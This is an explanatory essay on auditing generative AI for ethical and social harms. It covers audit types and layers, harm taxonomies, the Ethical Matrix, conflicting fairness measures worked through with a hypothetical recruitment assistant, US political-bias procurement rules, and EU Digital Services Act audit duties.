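# Auditing generative AI for ethical and social harms: scope, auditors and methods

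## What an audit of generative AI is and why one is asked for

An audit is a systematic and independent examination in which an auditor gathers evidence about a system or an organisation, judges it against stated criteria and reports the result to others. Accountants audit company books, and inspectors audit workplaces for safety. Researchers have audited algorithms since about 2014 and, more recently, generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code. An ethical and social-impact audit covers a generative AI system's effects on people and society, from unfair treatment of job applicants to the electricity used in training.

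Most generative AI products run on a foundation model, which one company trains for general use and many others adapt to their own tasks. The company that trains the model is the developer. An organisation that builds a product on the model, or puts such a product to use, is a deployer.

A hypothetical staffing firm pays for access to a commercial language model and builds a recruitment assistant on it. The assistant drafts job adverts, ranks CVs and answers applicants' questions by chat. The firm, which is the deployer, has never seen the data on which the developer trained the model, and the developer knows nothing about the jobs or the people who apply for them. An applicant whom the assistant ranks 140th out of 200 sees only a rejection message.

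### Benchmarks, red teams, impact assessments and certificates

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. TruthfulQA, for example, measures how truthfully a language model answers 817 questions in 38 subject areas, including health care and politics. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) counts TruthfulQA among an auditor's useful tools, but warns that a strong score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. The model behind the hypothetical recruitment assistant could score very well on TruthfulQA and still give an applicant the wrong closing date.

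In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. They find problems that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, but how many they find depends on their skill, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. A red team that finds nothing has therefore shown rather little unless the reader knows who the testers were, how long they tried and what access they had.

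An auditor may well use both methods. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four terms. Evaluation measures some property of a system or a company. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. Assessment covers either or both, and an audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims so that outsiders can rely on the conclusion. By this definition, there was very little auditing of leading AI developers at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist, although they also class one outside review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In that review, the evaluation organisation METR examined a risk report from the AI company Anthropic.

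An organisation that plans to launch a system usually makes the impact assessment, which forecasts whom the system will affect and how. Auditors use this assessment as evidence. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) recommends that auditors of products check that the builders made an impact assessment and followed good practice when making it.

They also distinguish audits from certification. A certifier needs a standard written in advance and an institution that protects the integrity of the process. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also stand alone. The auditor of the hypothetical recruitment assistant might report that it ranks equally qualified men and women differently, and explain why that matters. A certifier could pass or fail the product only if a standard already set the largest acceptable difference.

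### Why anyone asks for an audit

Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing is promising for three reasons: regular procedure and openness improve governance, foresight in design catches risks before they harm anyone, and an auditor independent of the organisation judges it more objectively.

The first idea is about documentation. A developer that must write down and justify its design choices has to face the trade-offs among them, and it leaves a record others can check. Prevention matters especially where victims cannot see the harm. If the hypothetical assistant marks down applicants who took time off to raise children, those applicants will probably never find out, so complaints will not reveal the fault. On independence, Mökander and colleagues observe that a company's own quality experts may miss critical flaws through confirmation bias, and that managers can ignore internal recommendations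 that threaten the business.

These are assumptions about how organisations behave, and other industries have produced counterexamples. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also note that financial auditors can follow their regular procedures and still miss the larger problem. The three ideas explain why an audit could be worth having, but the value of a given audit depends on who did it, what they saw and what happened afterwards.

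People ask for audits for different reasons. Legislators want to know whether companies obey a rule. New York City, for instance, requires independent audits of AI that employers use in employment decisions. Companies commission audits, often from the big accounting firms, to find risks in their own technology. Non-profit groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League investigate companies to inform the public. Brundage and colleagues add investors, insurers and business customers, who must decide whether to rely on systems they cannot inspect. More openness would only partly help them, since companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and it takes an expert to interpret the rest. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

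### From housing tests to audit laws

The word "audit" came into AI from field experiments on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran what they called audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Other researchers used the method to study hiring. They sent employers fictitious CVs with equal education and experience but different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and counted the replies.

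*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using this method on internet platforms, and the study of AI auditing dates from that paper. Its opening example is SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive. In 1984 US regulators ordered that the ranking criteria be disclosed to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that such disclosure would be enough for modern algorithms, because programmers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate and the bad behaviour may appear only when the code runs on particular data. This concern applies even more to a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

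So they set out five designs. An auditor could read the code, survey users about what they see, send a platform automated queries, use a program to run fake accounts, or recruit people as testers. They preferred recruiting testers, partly because American computer-misuse law made it risky for a program to pose as a user, while paying a person to do the same looked safe. They thought this distinction was absurd.

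These audits differ a good deal from financial audits, as Sandvig and colleagues acknowledged. The housing and CV studies were experiments on people without their knowledge or consent. In 2023 Mökander and colleagues described the two traditions as a narrow and a broad conception of AI auditing. In the narrow conception, the auditor feeds a system different inputs and studies the outputs. In the broad one, the auditor also examines how the company develops its software and manages quality. Both meanings are still in use, so one person who promises an audit of the hypothetical recruitment assistant may mean a week of sending it invented CVs, while another may mean several months of interviews and document review.

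The audit laws of 2026 belong mostly to the broad tradition. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a shift from developers' own reports to independent verification. On 6 July Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). On 31 August the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act, a first for an AI chatbot according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). On 9 September California enacted two laws, one of which creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*).

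A law can require an audit without requiring it to cover social harms. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant without examining discrimination in hiring.

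### Why older audits fit generative AI badly

Before foundation models, an AI audit usually examined a system with one job in a known setting, such as reading X-rays or screening CVs. The auditor could specify the inputs, the expected outputs and who might be harmed by a mistake, and then count the mistakes.

Generative systems have no such short list of right answers. The hypothetical assistant could word the same job advert in thousands of acceptable ways and thousands of faintly off-putting ones, and the result changes with the wording of the request. Mökander and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully protect against the risks in advance. The developer also cannot foresee every setting in which the model will be used. The model that ranks CVs for the staffing firm may also draft legal letters for one customer and tutor children for another, and a result from one of these uses is weak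 evidence about the others.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. If the hypothetical assistant ranks older applicants near the bottom, the cause could be the developer's training data, the staffing firm's instructions to the model, or a combination that neither company could have found alone. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues called the division of responsibility between developers and downstream companies an unresolved question, and an audit of only the developer or only the staffing firm will not resolve it.

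The system under audit may also keep changing. Programmers continually retrain open models and upload them again to sharing sites such as Hugging Face, so an auditor must decide which version to examine and when. Commercial developers also update their systems, often without letting outside assessors examine the new version. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. If the developer replaced the model behind the hypothetical assistant in May, an audit from March would need to be at least partly repeated.

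### The kinds of audit

A compliance audit compares a system or a company with a fixed standard, while a risk audit is an open-ended search for what could go wrong. In 2023 Mökander and colleagues argued that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance about language models, because standards had not yet emerged and because models serve too many purposes for the rules of any one sector to cover. The laws of 2026 have weakened the first reason but not the second. The Illinois act illustrates the second, since a clear standard can still leave out a harm that a particular group of people cares about.

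Audits also differ in timing. An auditor who works before release can prevent harm, but must guess how people will use the system. After release, the auditor can observe actual effects, either once (a snapshot) or continuously. Most AI audits have been snapshots. Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing a language model must include some continuous monitoring after release, because models can show unexpected abilities and some keep learning from new data. Monitoring everything continuously would be expensive and mostly pointless, though. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest that auditors return periodically to things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, review the system again after a new release or a serious incident, and leave the fast-changing behaviour of the live product to automated checks.

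An organisation carries out an internal, or first-party, audit on itself, while someone independent carries out an external, or third-party, audit. External auditors are easier to believe but can see less than internal ones. Mökander and colleagues choose external audits because they think legally required audits must above all be trustworthy. They then have to solve the problem of access.

External auditors can work with the company or against it. Sandvig and colleagues assumed that the companies with the most to hide would resist audits hardest, so they mostly designed audits that need no permission. Mökander and colleagues argue instead that auditing a language model requires the developer's active collaboration, because the developer has the expertise and the resources. They concede that people may reasonably doubt the independence of an auditor who collaborates. An auditor can't have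 both full independence and full access. Without the developer's help, an auditor of the hypothetical assistant's model can publish freely but sees only outputs. Reading the training records means working on terms that the developer has agreed to.

### Three layers, and the case for auditing only products

Mökander and colleagues proposed in 2023 that auditors of language models work at three layers, and the 2024 chapter extended the scheme to generative AI as a whole. In a governance audit, the auditor examines the developer's procedures, records, incentives and responsibilities. In a model audit, the auditor tests the trained model before anyone builds it into products. In an application audit, the auditor examines a product, its purpose and its effects on people. Governance audits derive from the auditing of IT departments, model audits from testing and verification in computer science,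 and application audits from the safety certification of consumer goods. Application auditors are meant to use the limits found in model audits to decide what to examine, and developers are meant to be told about harms that appear in products. The layers overlap. Training data, for example, concerns both governance and model auditors. The scheme leaves out governance audits of deployers such as the hypothetical staffing firm, because the companies building on these models are too many and too scattered to audit easily.

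Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the two upper layers as well as the product, even though the harm happens in the product, in a particular country and under particular laws. In their view, some risks can be managed only in the product, but others, such as those that come from the choice of training data, are best handled upstream, and a developer owes reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm at the stages it controls. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

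The reply refutes the claim that only products need auditing, but it does less to show how much effort each layer deserves. Mökander and colleagues support looking upstream with the example of commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph and made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved their programs once researchers published the finding, which suggests that the problem had been poor risk management. But the researchers found the fault by testing commercial systems from outside, which supports the objection. The 2024 chapter also concedes that governance audits affect most kinds of harm only indirectly, and that what counts as unjust discrimination varies with context and jurisdiction. It would still require governance and model audits of every developer and use application audits more selectively. For harms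 in hiring, that order of priority seems backwards unless the selection reliably picks out products like the hypothetical recruitment assistant.

In such a case, the upper layers are mainly useful for diagnosis. The hypothetical staffing firm can rewrite its instructions to the model, switch off the ranking function or change supplier, but it cannot clean the developer's training data. An auditor with access only to the product could show that the rankings are skewed but might be unable to say which of these steps would correct them.

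## Deciding which harms the audit covers

No audit covers everything, so someone has to choose the harms before choosing the tests. An auditor who spent the whole budget on the hypothetical recruitment assistant's rankings, for example, could miss that its chat function quotes applicants the wrong salary. Published lists of harms are a sensible place to start, but they differ more than their similar headings suggest.

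### Four lists of harms

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas and marked each as observed or anticipated. Most of them worked at the AI company DeepMind, and they finished the paper in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They left out harms from training, such as the treatment of data labellers, and harms that depend on a specific application. The second omission matters for the hypothetical recruitment assistant because ranking CVs is a specific application. Mökander and colleagues still organised their 2024 auditing scheme around the six areas because they judged that many of the risks apply to every kind of generative AI.

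In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) started instead from what can be evaluated, and where. After workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, they named seven things to examine in a base system, meaning one not yet given a purpose, and five to examine among people and in society. They have since revised the work as a chapter for an Oxford handbook. Their list is the broadest of the four and the only one with a separate category for the labour of data workers.

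The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists twelve risks in the generative AI version of its voluntary guide for organisations, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). NIST included only risks for which evidence already existed. None of the twelve definitions includes job loss, and the guide mentions the labour market only as an example of an effect that reaches beyond any single system.

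Brundage and colleagues have the shortest list, with four categories, because they want auditors to focus on harms that follow directly from what an AI company does or fails to do. One category, emergent social phenomena, covers addiction to AI, emotional dependence on it, psychosis that it triggers or worsens, and cases where it helps people harm themselves. They compared their categories with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI or caused no very serious harm. This check is limited, at least for social harms, because the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed.

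| List | Categories | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; automation, access and environment | Harms from training, including data work; specific applications; models that combine text with images or other media; distant capabilities; benefits |
| Solaiman and colleagues | Base system: bias and stereotypes; cultural values and sensitive content; unequal performance; environmental costs; privacy; financial costs; data and moderation labour. People and society: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; ecosystem and environment | Models built into robots, vehicles and drones; harms that do not follow from current methods |
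| NIST | Weapons information; confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environment; bias and homogenisation; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; value chain | Speculative future risks; job loss and data work as risks in their own right |
| Brundage and colleagues | Intentional misuse; unintended system behaviour; information security; emergent social phenomena | Gradual loss of skills; economic change; society's growing dependence on electricity for AI; discrimination as a named category |

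The list by Brundage and colleagues would be a poor starting point for auditing a hiring product. They wrote it for audits of the most capable developers, and an auditor who used it for the hypothetical staffing firm could finish without comparing how men and women fare. Combining all four lists avoids that mistake but gives the auditor far more harms than anyone could test for.

### What the harms have looked like

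A representational harm demeans or erases a group, as when a language model always describes a family as a father, a mother and a child. An allocative harm gives a group less of some good, such as jobs or credit. Solaiman and colleagues describe one that is easy to overlook. Developers often charge by the token, a fragment of text, and a model may break a sentence into more tokens if its language was rare in the training data, so people who write in that language pay more for the same request. Solaiman and colleagues also cite evidence that software for detecting machine-written text often wrongly flags the writing of non-native speakers. A recruiter who used such software to filter cover letters would reject some applicants because of how they write English.

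Privacy harms occur in images as well as in text. Mökander and colleagues cite research showing that the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion memorise some of their training pictures closely enough for an attacker to recover them.

They also give two cases of deliberate misuse that the press reported in 2023. People used generative tools to make pornographic images and videos of the Twitch streamer QTCinderella and sold them without her knowledge. Scammers used generated audio to imitate the voices of distressed relatives on the telephone and took millions of dollars from thousands of people.

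Generative AI can give people false information without anyone intending it to. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* describes two cases. In March 2024, reporters found that a New York City government chatbot was wrongly telling users that the law let landlords refuse people who pay with housing aid and let bosses keep part of their staff's tips. In a worse case, in May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew Tessa, a chatbot on its website, after users posted screenshots of its diet advice, which included a "safe daily calorie deficit".

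Tessa's advice might have been harmless on a general fitness site. A list of harms can remind an auditor to check for bad advice, but the auditor can't tell who that advice would hurt without knowing who uses the product.

### Who could get hurt, and how

The Ethical Matrix is a table for deciding which harms an audit covers. The consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing developed it from an older bioethics framework, and its staff explain it in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The auditor first lists everyone the system affects in its intended use, including the people who build and operate it, and gives each group a row. A subgroup with its own concerns gets a separate row.

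Then the auditor describes the system in plain words to representatives of each group and asks how it could fail them, how that would hurt them, and how it could help them. Their answers become the columns of the table. Each cell gets a colour: red if someone could suffer grave harm or the system would break a fixed rule such as a law, yellow for a lesser concern, and green if the system serves that group well. The auditor chooses the colour based on how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly it would hurt them. The table should change as new groups and complaints turn up.

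The consultancy's staff fill in a matrix for Tessa, with red cells for toxic advice to visitors with eating disorders and for the association's loss of public trust. They argue that an audit along these lines could have prevented the failure. They may be right, but they drew up the matrix after the failure was public and, as they acknowledge, imagined the stakeholders' answers. The exercise is therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence that it finds harms.

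In a matrix for the hypothetical recruitment assistant, the obvious rows are applicants, the staffing firm, its recruiters, the employers who are its clients, and the developer. Applicants need several rows because different applicants have reason to fear different parts of the system, such as the ranking for someone who took three years off to raise children, or the chat for someone with limited English. The matrix also needs a row for people who read an advert and decided not to apply. They are hard to interview because nobody has their names, but an off-putting advert harms them more than anyone else in the matrix.

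Unfair ranking would be red for applicants and yellow for client employers, who would lose good candidates. A CV leak would be red for applicants and for the firm. Time saved reading CVs would be green for the firm, though the recruiters might colour that cell differently.

### From the matrix to a scope

Mökander and colleagues propose three criteria for choosing which characteristics of a model to test. A characteristic should be socially and ethically relevant, which means the auditor can link it to a specific risk. It should carry over predictably to the products that others build on the model. Tools and methods for assessing it should also exist.

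These criteria were written for model audits, so an auditor of a product has to adapt them. The second criterion matters when the auditor wants to save work by relying on someone else's tests of the underlying model, because those results have to carry over to the product. Tests on the finished product don't have this requirement.

The third criterion is more troublesome, because an auditor who applies it strictly will drop every harm that is hard to measure, however grave. It is better to treat it as a question about method. If a harm is relevant but nobody can measure it within the budget, it should stay in the scope with the label "not tested" and the reason. A scope for the hypothetical recruitment assistant might then look like this:

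| Harm | Who bears it | Would a test of the model alone be enough? | Can the auditor measure it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally qualified applicants rank lower because of sex, age, ethnicity or a career break | Applicants in those groups | No, the firm's instructions also shape the ranking | Yes, with CVs that differ in one detail | Test first |
| Wrong answers about pay, deadlines or conditions | All applicants, especially those with limited English | No | Yes, against the firm's own records | Test |
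| Disclosure of one applicant's data to another | All applicants | Partly; the firm's own data store needs a separate test | Partly, since failed attempts do not prove safety | Test |
| Adverts that put some groups off | People who never apply | Partly | The wording now, the effect on applications only over months | Test wording, then monitor |
| Recruiters accept the ranking without reading CVs | Applicants near the bottom | No, it depends on the workplace | Yes, from logs and observation | Test |
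| Electricity use and poor conditions in data work | People outside the firm | Neither a model test nor a product test would show it | Only with the developer's records | Ask the developer; otherwise "not tested" |
| Recruiters lose their jobs | The firm's staff | No | The number of posts, but hardly the cause | Record without a pass or fail |
| Help with making weapons | The public | Yes, mostly | Yes | Leave to an auditor of the developer |

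The last row is an example of a very serious harm that still falls outside a sensible scope. A person who wanted such help would be very unlikely to look for it in a recruitment chat, and the developer's auditor is much better placed to test for it.

### Why the choice is a value judgement

Another careful auditor could fill in the same table differently without making a mistake. Better data can make facial recognition less racially biased, but collecting it intrudes on people's privacy. Mökander and colleagues use this example to argue that broad words such as fairness hide disagreements, which an audit can reveal but not settle.

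NIST observes that a harm makes things worse than some baseline, and that people can disagree about the right baseline when the complaint is about a gap between groups. Suppose the hypothetical assistant ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, but the recruiters it replaced ranked women much lower. The assistant has helped women compared with the old recruiters, but it harms them compared with equal treatment. NIST mostly avoids this problem by choosing examples in which someone is worse off than they would be without any AI. That is reasonable in a general guide, but an auditor of a hiring product cannot choose which cases come up, and should state the baseline in the scope.

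Auditors also have to decide what "equally qualified" means. The consultancy behind the Ethical Matrix recommends comparing groups only after allowing for legitimate factors, such as experience and education, and arguing openly about which factors are legitimate. Its staff give the example of American mortgages, where lenders rely on credit scores that are lower on average for Black and Hispanic applicants. Mortgage payments have long counted towards these scores, but rent has counted only since 2014 and only in some versions, so the scores favour homeowners. Past racial discrimination in lending, in turn, affects who owns a home today. If an analyst treats the credit score as a legitimate factor, part of the gap in refusals disappears from the results. Allowing for years of unbroken employment could hide part of a gap in hiring in the same way.

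Someone also has to choose how large a gap matters, because mathematics alone can't settle it. When Colorado's insurance regulator drafted tests for racial discrimination in life insurance, the draft required further investigation if a difference in approval rates was statistically significant and larger than five percentage points.

### When fairness measures conflict

Suppose that everyone agreed on who is qualified. There would still be several ways to check whether the hypothetical assistant treats two groups fairly, and they can contradict one another. Three common measures are:

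- Precision: of the applicants whom the assistant puts forward, the share who are qualified.
- True-positive rate: of the qualified applicants, the share whom it puts forward.
- False-positive rate: of the unqualified applicants, the share whom it puts forward anyway.

In a hypothetical case, two groups have 1,000 applicants each, with 50% qualified in group A and 20% in group B. The assistant's precision and true-positive rate are both 0.8 for each group, which looks like equal treatment.

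| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and put forward | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Unqualified but put forward | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants put forward | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get through as an unqualified applicant from group B. Nobody programmed this difference. It follows from the arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

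false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

With precision and the true-positive rate both at 0.8, the part of the formula before p equals 0.2. The last fraction is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false-positive rates are 20% and 5%. If precision and the true-positive rate are equal across groups, the false-positive rates can match only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the assistant never puts forward an unqualified person (leaving aside an assistant that puts forward nobody).

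Matching the false-positive rates would mean lowering group A's to 5%. To do that while keeping precision at 80%, the assistant would have to put forward only 100 of group A's 500 qualified applicants instead of 400. If it kept all 400, it could put forward only 25 unqualified applicants, and precision for group A would rise to 94% while group B's stayed at 80%.

Selection rates also differ between the groups. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the group with the lowest selection rate should reach at least four-fifths of the highest. Here 20% is only two-fifths of 50%. To satisfy the rule without turning away anyone from group A, the assistant would have to put forward 400 people from group B, at least half of them unqualified.

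The right measure depends on which mistakes matter most. A qualified applicant cares about the true-positive rate, while a client employer cares about precision. For the hypothetical assistant, the true-positive rate seems the best main measure because the red cell in the matrix is about qualified people losing a chance of work. The auditor should publish the other measures beside it so that readers can see there was a choice.

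### The dispute over political bias

People disagree about which behaviour counts as political bias. Solaiman and colleagues classify political ideology under cultural values and hold that generative AI systems cannot be neutral or objective. But US federal policy since 2025 has been that systems should be neutral.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies that buy language models. Under these instructions, a model must be truthful when users ask for facts and must admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be nonpartisan, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or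 ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of an ideological dogma, as quoted in Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), but OMB's restatement omits this example.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. They must request documents such as the developer's acceptable-use policy and its summaries of how it built and tested the model. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of prompts on political topics, and about any changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory.

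One argument for these rules is that a civil servant who asks a model for facts cannot see what the developer trained it to favour, and a slant in one widely used model would reach many people. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* traces the order to concerns that models could undermine Republican and conservative causes. On a generous reading, the rule about partisan judgements mainly requires disclosure, since it allows a judgement that the user requested or can easily discover.

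Opponents mainly object that the principles are vague. In August, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other advocacy groups asked the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, to drop the principles from its draft contract terms. They argued that nobody had defined "objectivity" or "ideological neutrality" or explained how to measure them. Yet the government could test models with its own benchmarks and cancel contracts over the results, so developers might adjust their models to please whichever administration was in power. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the draft, and that the principles were among the points in dispute.

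GSA gave way on much of the wording. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause that took effect on 19 October no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements, and instead calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. It also caps what a contractor must pay towards decommissioning at 25% of the affected order after a termination for cause. But the government may still test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend the model at any time. The coalition's complaint about undefined standards therefore still has merit.

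The argument about wording reflects a disagreement about where bias comes from. Weidinger and colleagues trace much of it to training data that overrepresents some groups, so they would see a developer who corrects the model's defaults as reducing a harm. Someone who shares the concerns behind the executive order may see the correction as the bias. If a developer trains a model to stop writing "he" in job adverts for engineers, one auditor could record the change as a repair and another could record it as an ideological judgement, from identical test results.

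Perfect neutrality may be impossible, but an auditor can still test whether a model treats political parties differently, for example by writing a campaign speech for one party and refusing to write one for the other. The auditor can publish the prompts, the answers and the size of the gap so that anyone can check the result. Such tests are harder when the evidence on a question favours one side, because equal treatment then conflicts with truthfulness. Deciding which prompts are mirror images of each other is also partly a political decision.

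The dispute would affect the hypothetical staffing firm if a federal agency wanted to buy its product. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies where a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. Few applicants ask a recruitment chat about politics, so it would be more relevant to test whether an applicant drops in the ranking after listing voluntary work for one party rather than the other.

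### Harms that an audit can record but not cure

The National Eating Disorders Association replaced a telephone helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used in 2022, with Tessa. It closed the helpline in May 2023 and laid off the five paid employees who staffed it. Those five people would still have lost their jobs if an auditor had caught the bad diet advice and the association had corrected it. The retrospective matrix for Tessa lists the association's saving on staff as a benefit but has no row for the employees it laid off.

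An auditor could add the row and report how many jobs were lost. But no adjustment to the chatbot would restore those jobs, and it is up to managers or legislators to decide whether an organisation should replace staff with software. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the consultancy's staff describe the auditor's role as locating and measuring problems, while others try to solve them.

It is doubtful whether effects on a whole economy can even be measured. If the hypothetical staffing firm employs 30 recruiters this year and 20 next year, the assistant may be the reason, or business may be slow. Brundage and colleagues set such structural changes aside when they designed their framework, though they say they have no objection to auditing them. They suggest that companies could publish information to help others deal with these changes.

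An audit of one organisation can miss harms that arise across many. NIST warns of algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. If 50 staffing firms all ranked CVs with one model, every firm might reject an applicant with an unusual career. An auditor at any single firm would find only one low score. Only a regulator or a researcher with data from many firms could see the pattern.

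### Testing what is easy to test

Auditors most often get the scope wrong by choosing harms to fit the available tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors easily, and often unintentionally, examine "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". For example, a developer's main public product is usually the easiest to examine, but a version customised for one client may have weaker safeguards. Mökander and colleagues add that some popular benchmarks are so narrow or easy that they make a model look better than it is.

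Solaiman and colleagues find the same tendency in research on bias. Race and gender get more attention than other characteristics, many tests compare only two groups, and developers may test a multilingual system only in English. One practical reason is that combinations of characteristics multiply quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status already make 80 groups, so a vacancy with 200 applicants has fewer than three people in each on average. The law also limits some tests. For example, auditors are often not allowed to keep the reference material they would need to test directly whether an image generator can produce sexual images of children.

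An auditor of the hypothetical recruitment assistant would face the same temptation. Swapping male and female names on CVs takes an afternoon. Finding out whether recruiters still read the CVs at the bottom of the list takes weeks in the firm's office, and finding people who never applied is harder still. The report could contain thousands of name comparisons and nothing about career breaks, even if applicants had feared those most.

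A reader can detect this failure by comparing the matrix with the list of tests. Every red cell should have a test or a stated reason for not having one. If the auditor made no matrix, or made one only after choosing the tests, the reader cannot tell whether the auditor tested for the harms that mattered or for the convenient ones.

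## Finding out what the law requires

An auditor can't drop a row from the matrix if a law requires someone to examine that harm, so the auditor has to find out which laws apply, and whom each one covers, before settling the scope. The criteria for coverage differ. Illinois goes by the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue, while the EU's platform law counts monthly users. The EU's AI Act depends mostly on what a product is for, and China's rules depend on whether a service could sway public opinion. The hypothetical staffing firm has trained no model and has far fewer than 45 million users, but it ranks job applicants, so it should read the AI Act first if it works in the EU.

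### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had been in that search engine category before.

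The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027, and PPC Land gives the end of December 2026, which is nearly the same. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which doesn't fit a four-month period starting on 31 August. It is safer to take dates from the regulator or the statute.

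From then on, OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year. The Commission lists illegal content and negative effects on minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that media pluralism counts too, so OpenAI should also look at how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of news publishers. The designation also gives outside researchers a right to request data.

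OpenAI must then pay an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year. Article 37 of the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, gives the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and forbids the company to influence the work. The auditor judges whether the company met its duties under the act and any codes of conduct it has joined. This compliance audit covers whether OpenAI properly assessed and reduced the risks to children, but does not measure how many children ChatGPT has harmed.

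The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the report must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to set out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why.

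The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for carrying out these audits. An auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that the audit has missed no misstatement. Under the regulation's recitals, however, auditors should base their criteria on the benchmarks that the company itself uses to monitor compliance. If the company meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the right conclusion is "positive with comments".

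Suppose a chatbot company aims to catch 80% of the conversations in which a child mentions self-harm, and the auditor finds that it catches 82%. The auditor would probably have to record compliance and could question the 80% target only in a comment. The comments in these reports are therefore worth reading before the opinion.

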